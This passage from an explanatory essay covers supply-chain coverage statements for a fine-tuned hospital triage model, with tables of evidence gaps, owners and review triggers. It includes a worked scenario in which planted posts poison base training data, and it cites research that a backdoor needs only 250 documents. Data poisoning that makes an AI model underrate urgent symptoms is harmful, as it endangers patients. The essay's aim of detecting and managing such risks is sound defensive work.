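The levels cover different things, so a higher level does not always include the lower ones. For example, researchers can reproduce a model's behaviour even if no one signed the original file. The supplier should therefore list every level that applies and name whoever repeated any of the work, since a replay by its own staff is weaker evidence than one by an outside laboratory.

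For data, the two highest levels can apply only to processing. A developer can filter and tokenize the same web pages again and get identical files, but that does not show who wrote the pages or why. Open-1B's auditors can likewise repeat its training steps and get identical results.

A high level for code also gives no information about data. SLSA similarly rates a build separately from its dependencies. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that if a build could not reach a level until all its dependencies had, developers would have to start at the beginning of the supply chain, often with the least risky component. Separate ratings let developers start where the risk is greatest. A buyer also has to read every row, because an average over nine artifacts could hide the one with almost no evidence.

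### A coverage statement for a triage model

Suppose the hospital's supplier also sells a triage model. It reads a nurse's note about a patient arriving in the emergency department and suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. The supplier fine-tuned it from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The publisher of the open-weight model signs the weights but discloses little about the training data.

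The supplier's statement of 1 October 2026 has nine rows. The first table identifies each artifact and shows what is missing. The hashes are again shortened to four characters.

| Artifact | Identifier | Evidence level | What is missing | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Commit 4e1b, with its lock file | Signed | The source code of two packages | Unknown: the packages do not identify it |
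| Container image | Image hash 91c3 | Provenance attested; replayed bit for bit on the supplier's second platform | The source code of one GPU library | Withheld: the vendor supplies only a binary |
| Base weights | Repository commit 7d20; file hash a5f8 | Signed by the publisher | Pretraining logs and checkpoints | Withheld by the publisher |
| Base training data | The names of five public collections | Named only | The collections' versions, the processing code and the licensed sources | Versions and code unknown: the publisher has not replied. Licensed sources withheld as trade secrets |
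| Fine-tuning data | Manifest root 2b6e, for 48,000 notes | Signed | The text of 312 notes | Deleted at patients' request after training |
| Preference data | File hash e07a, for 6,200 pairs of answers | Hashed | The raters' instructions for 900 pairs | Unknown: a contractor did not keep them |
| Run log | Log hash 5c44 | Signed | The reason for a restart at step 1,800 | Unknown: the engineer left no note |
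| Final weights | Version 2.1; file hash f3d9 | Provenance attested | A repeat of the training | Not attempted: the run used routines whose results can vary |
| Quantized copy | File hash 08be | Replayed bit for bit from the final weights by the supplier | Results for 1,500 of 2,000 test cases | Not finished before release |

The second table gives the consequences of each gap and who is responsible for it.

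| Artifact | Resulting risk | Compensating check | Owner | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | A tampered package could alter the training | Scan both packages for known flaws and train without internet access | Supplier's software lead | A security notice for any package in the lock file |
| Container image | A fault in the library could corrupt the weights | Compare sample calculations with those of a slower, open routine | Supplier's software lead | A vendor notice or a new library version |
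| Base weights | They could contain a backdoor | Test for known triggers and unexpected answers | Supplier's model lead | A warning or new release from the publisher |
| Base training data | It could contain harmful text that the supplier cannot search for | Test the model for the effects of each reported fault | Supplier's data lead | A reported fault in any widely used collection |
| Fine-tuning data | Nobody can inspect the deleted notes or rebuild the exact dataset | Keep counts by hospital, age group and urgency | Supplier's privacy officer | A deletion request or a corrected urgency rating |
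| Preference data | Raters may have followed an outdated rule on urgency | Have two nurses rate 200 of the 900 pairs again | Supplier's clinical lead | A change to the triage rules |
| Run log | The restart may have followed a fault that nobody recorded | Compare the checkpoints from before and after it | Supplier's model lead | An unexplained change in the model's answers |
| Final weights | An error in the recorded recipe could go unnoticed | Run every release on the same 2,000 past cases | Supplier's model lead | A new release or a lower test score |
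| Quantized copy | Rounding could lower some patients' urgency ratings | Have a nurse confirm every low rating | Hospital's safety officer | A new copy or the end of testing |

The container image and the quantized copy reach the highest level on the scale because the supplier made each of them twice and got the same file both times. But the quantized copy comes from a model pretrained on data that the supplier can identify only by name, and repeating the quantization doesn't show what the model learned from that data.

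One owner works for the hospital, because only the hospital can have its nurses confirm the ratings. Booth and colleagues recognise that several organisations may share responsibility for a model. They suggest that a buyer make an agreement with the producers that states who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest that it has done its part.

A plan with dates makes sense only for gaps that someone can close. The supplier could promise to run the remaining 1,500 test cases by 31 October 2026 and to repeat the fine-tuning in a deterministic mode by 31 March 2027. It cannot recover the deleted notes or the reason for the restart, but it can prevent another unexplained restart, for example by changing its training software so that no run resumes until an engineer enters a reason.

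The supplier can use an existing file format for all of this. CycloneDX 1.7, a standard published by Ecma International, includes machine learning models, claims, attestations and supporting evidence in its scope. A spreadsheet would also work at first, but the hospital could not search it automatically alongside its other inventories.

### A vague entry and a useful one

A supplier could fill in all nine rows and still tell the hospital very little. The two entries below describe the same gap in the base training data.

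| | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | "Some provenance information is unavailable" | The publisher names five public collections without their versions and withholds its licensed sources |
| What the supplier has tried | Nothing listed | It asked for the versions on 9 September 2026 and has had no reply |
| Risk | "Low" | The supplier cannot search for harmful text, which could lead the model to underrate a serious symptom |
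| Response | "We monitor the situation" | The data lead starts a test within two working days of a reported fault |

The supplier has no basis for the rating of "low", because it does not know how much harmful text the data contains, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor. The useful entry describes what could go wrong and what the supplier will do about it, though it does not give a probability either. The hospital can also check later whether the test started on time.

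### A fault in the base model's data

Suppose that on 3 November 2026 researchers find about 400 planted posts in HealthForum, one of the five collections that the publisher named. The posts describe jaw pain as a harmless dental problem, although it can be a sign of a heart attack. Only the releases from February to June 2025 contain them.

1. **Search the identifiers.** The supplier finds HealthForum in the row for base training data, without a version. It cannot tell whether the planted posts were in the training data, so it tells the hospital the same day that it is investigating.
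2. **Follow the lineage forward.** The base weights, the final weights and the quantized copy could all be affected. The code and the container image are not, but the strong evidence for them does not make the weights any safer.
3. **Search the supplier's own data.** The remaining fine-tuning notes contain none of the posts, and nobody can search the 312 deleted ones. The preference data contains no copies either, but an earlier version of the triage model wrote the answers and may have repeated the false claim. The clinical lead reads the 40 pairs that mention jaw pain.
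4. **Ask the publisher.** The data lead asks which release of HealthForum it used. Four days later, the publisher replies that it used the release from April 2025 but does not know whether its filters removed the posts.
5. **Test the model.** While waiting for the reply, the supplier writes 200 notes that describe likely heart attacks with jaw pain, then changes "jaw" to "arm" in a second set. The model gives too low an urgency to 14 patients in the first set and two in the second.
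6. **Protect patients.** The hospital stops using the model for patients with jaw pain and has a nurse assess them directly.
7. **Revise the statement.** The supplier adds the HealthForum release and the test results, and sets a date for a corrected version of the model.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as 14 against two. The test does not prove that the planted posts caused it, because ordinary web pages may also connect jaw pain with dentists, but the hospital has to act whatever the cause.

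A clean result would not have settled the matter either. If the model had made no errors on the 200 notes with jaw pain, its true error rate on such notes could still have been about 1.5%. This comes from a common rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of tests to give an upper limit with 95% confidence:

3 / 200 = 0.015

The supplier can label these updates with existing SPDX relationships, which distinguish flaws that affect a component, flaws that do not and flaws still under investigation. CISA points to security advisories, which can carry such updates and spare buyers unnecessary work when a flaw does not affect them. It also asks authors to issue a revised SBOM when they discover new details about a component.

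If the planted posts had been in a collection the publisher had not named, a supplier that treated the five names as a complete list would have told the hospital that its model was unaffected. With the list marked "incomplete", the supplier would instead have to ask the publisher and run the same test. This is why the review trigger for base training data covers any widely used collection, not just the five listed.

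### Whether stated gaps help attackers and rivals

A list of weak points could help an attacker. M-22-18 reflected this concern by keeping suppliers' lists of unmet practices out of public view. Rivals might also learn which data a supplier bought or how it trained its model.

Disclosing some gaps would help an attacker more than disclosing others. The publisher's summary already shows that nobody outside can verify the base training data, so repeating this in the statement tells an attacker little. Revealing that the supplier does not monitor access to its preference data would be much riskier, because an attacker could use that immediately. The supplier should fix such a weakness before describing it to outsiders in detail, and warn affected customers privately if it cannot fix it quickly.

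A supplier can also produce three versions of the statement from the same master copy.

| | Internal version | Customer version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Staff and auditors | The hospital, under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone |
| Contents | Every field, with links to the evidence | All nine rows, without details that would help an intruder | Each artifact's evidence level and its type of gap |
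| Base training data | Letters to the publisher and all test results | The missing information, risk, checks, owner and review trigger | Named only; versions unknown, licensed sources withheld |
| Run log | The full log | The unexplained restart and the checkpoint comparison | Signed; one restart without a recorded reason |

Every version should keep all nine rows. If the supplier removed a row from the public version, readers could not tell whether the artifact was withheld or did not exist. The supplier can also publish a hash of the internal version, as it could for a private data manifest.

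CISA accepts access controls on SBOMs but says they should not stop authorised recipients from loading the data into trusted security tools. A customer version that the hospital could view only on the supplier's website would therefore be a poor choice, because the hospital could not search it during an incident.

Separate versions reduce the danger but do not remove it. A supplier with 300 customers has to assume that someone will eventually leak the customer version, and should leave out of that version anything that would cause serious harm if it became public.

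### Whether candid suppliers look worse

A hospital comparing two suppliers might prefer the one that admits fewer gaps, even if the other found more only because it looked harder. This would reward suppliers for keeping poor records, since a company that never checks its preference data will not find any missing instructions.

The federal rules may have created a similar incentive. An agency could accept a supplier that admitted a gap if the supplier had a satisfactory plan. But from June 2023 the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension, which gave both sides a reason to prefer a full attestation.

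Buyers can reduce this problem by asking every bidder to fill in the same nine rows and treating a blank as a gap. A supplier that reports 900 preference pairs without instructions has given better evidence than one that leaves the preference data row empty. Buyers can compare how serious the gaps are and whether the suppliers' checks address them. Counting gaps would be misleading, since a missing note about a restart matters less than a base dataset of unknown content.

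This depends on buyers who can judge the answers, and a small hospital may not have anyone with the time or training. Several hospitals could share a reviewer. OMB planned something similar for federal agencies. When several agencies depended on the same supplier's plan, OMB could name one agency to coordinate the work with that supplier for all of them.

### Whether anyone checks the statements

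A coverage statement is the supplier's own account. A signature does not make it accurate or complete, and CISA's minimum elements do not include methods for checking whether it is.

The hospital can check some rows itself by hashing the quantized copy, verifying the signature on the base weights and, if the supplier shares the final weights and the recipe, repeating the quantization. For other rows, it needs access to the supplier's records or an independent assessor. M-22-18 allowed agencies to accept an approved third party's assessment in place of a supplier's own attestation, and to require a third-party assessment for critical products.

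An assessor does not have to examine everything. Suppose one of the nine rows is false and the assessor picks three at random. The chance of picking the false one is 3/9, or about 33%. If two rows are false, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7) ≈ 58%

These figures assume that the assessor would recognise a false row after examining it. The supplier also should not know in advance which rows the assessor will pick, or it could prepare only those. The assessor should always check the rows that could do the most harm if false, such as the fine-tuning data.

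Statements can also become outdated. The review triggers help only if someone notices the event, so the supplier should also set a deadline for the next review. The European Commission asks developers who keep training a model on new data to update their public summaries every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a materially significant change. The hospital could write a similar interval into its contract.

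Vought argued that the federal rules favoured compliance over real investment in security, though his memorandum gives no figures on their costs or results. A supplier could likewise spend weeks perfecting its tables without anyone testing the model. To limit the work, the supplier can have its training software fill in the identifiers and hashes, and have staff write only the parts that need judgement.

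A claim that nothing is missing needs the most scrutiny. A supplier that marks its fine-tuning data "complete" should have to provide the log of every file the training job opened and say who could have altered that log.
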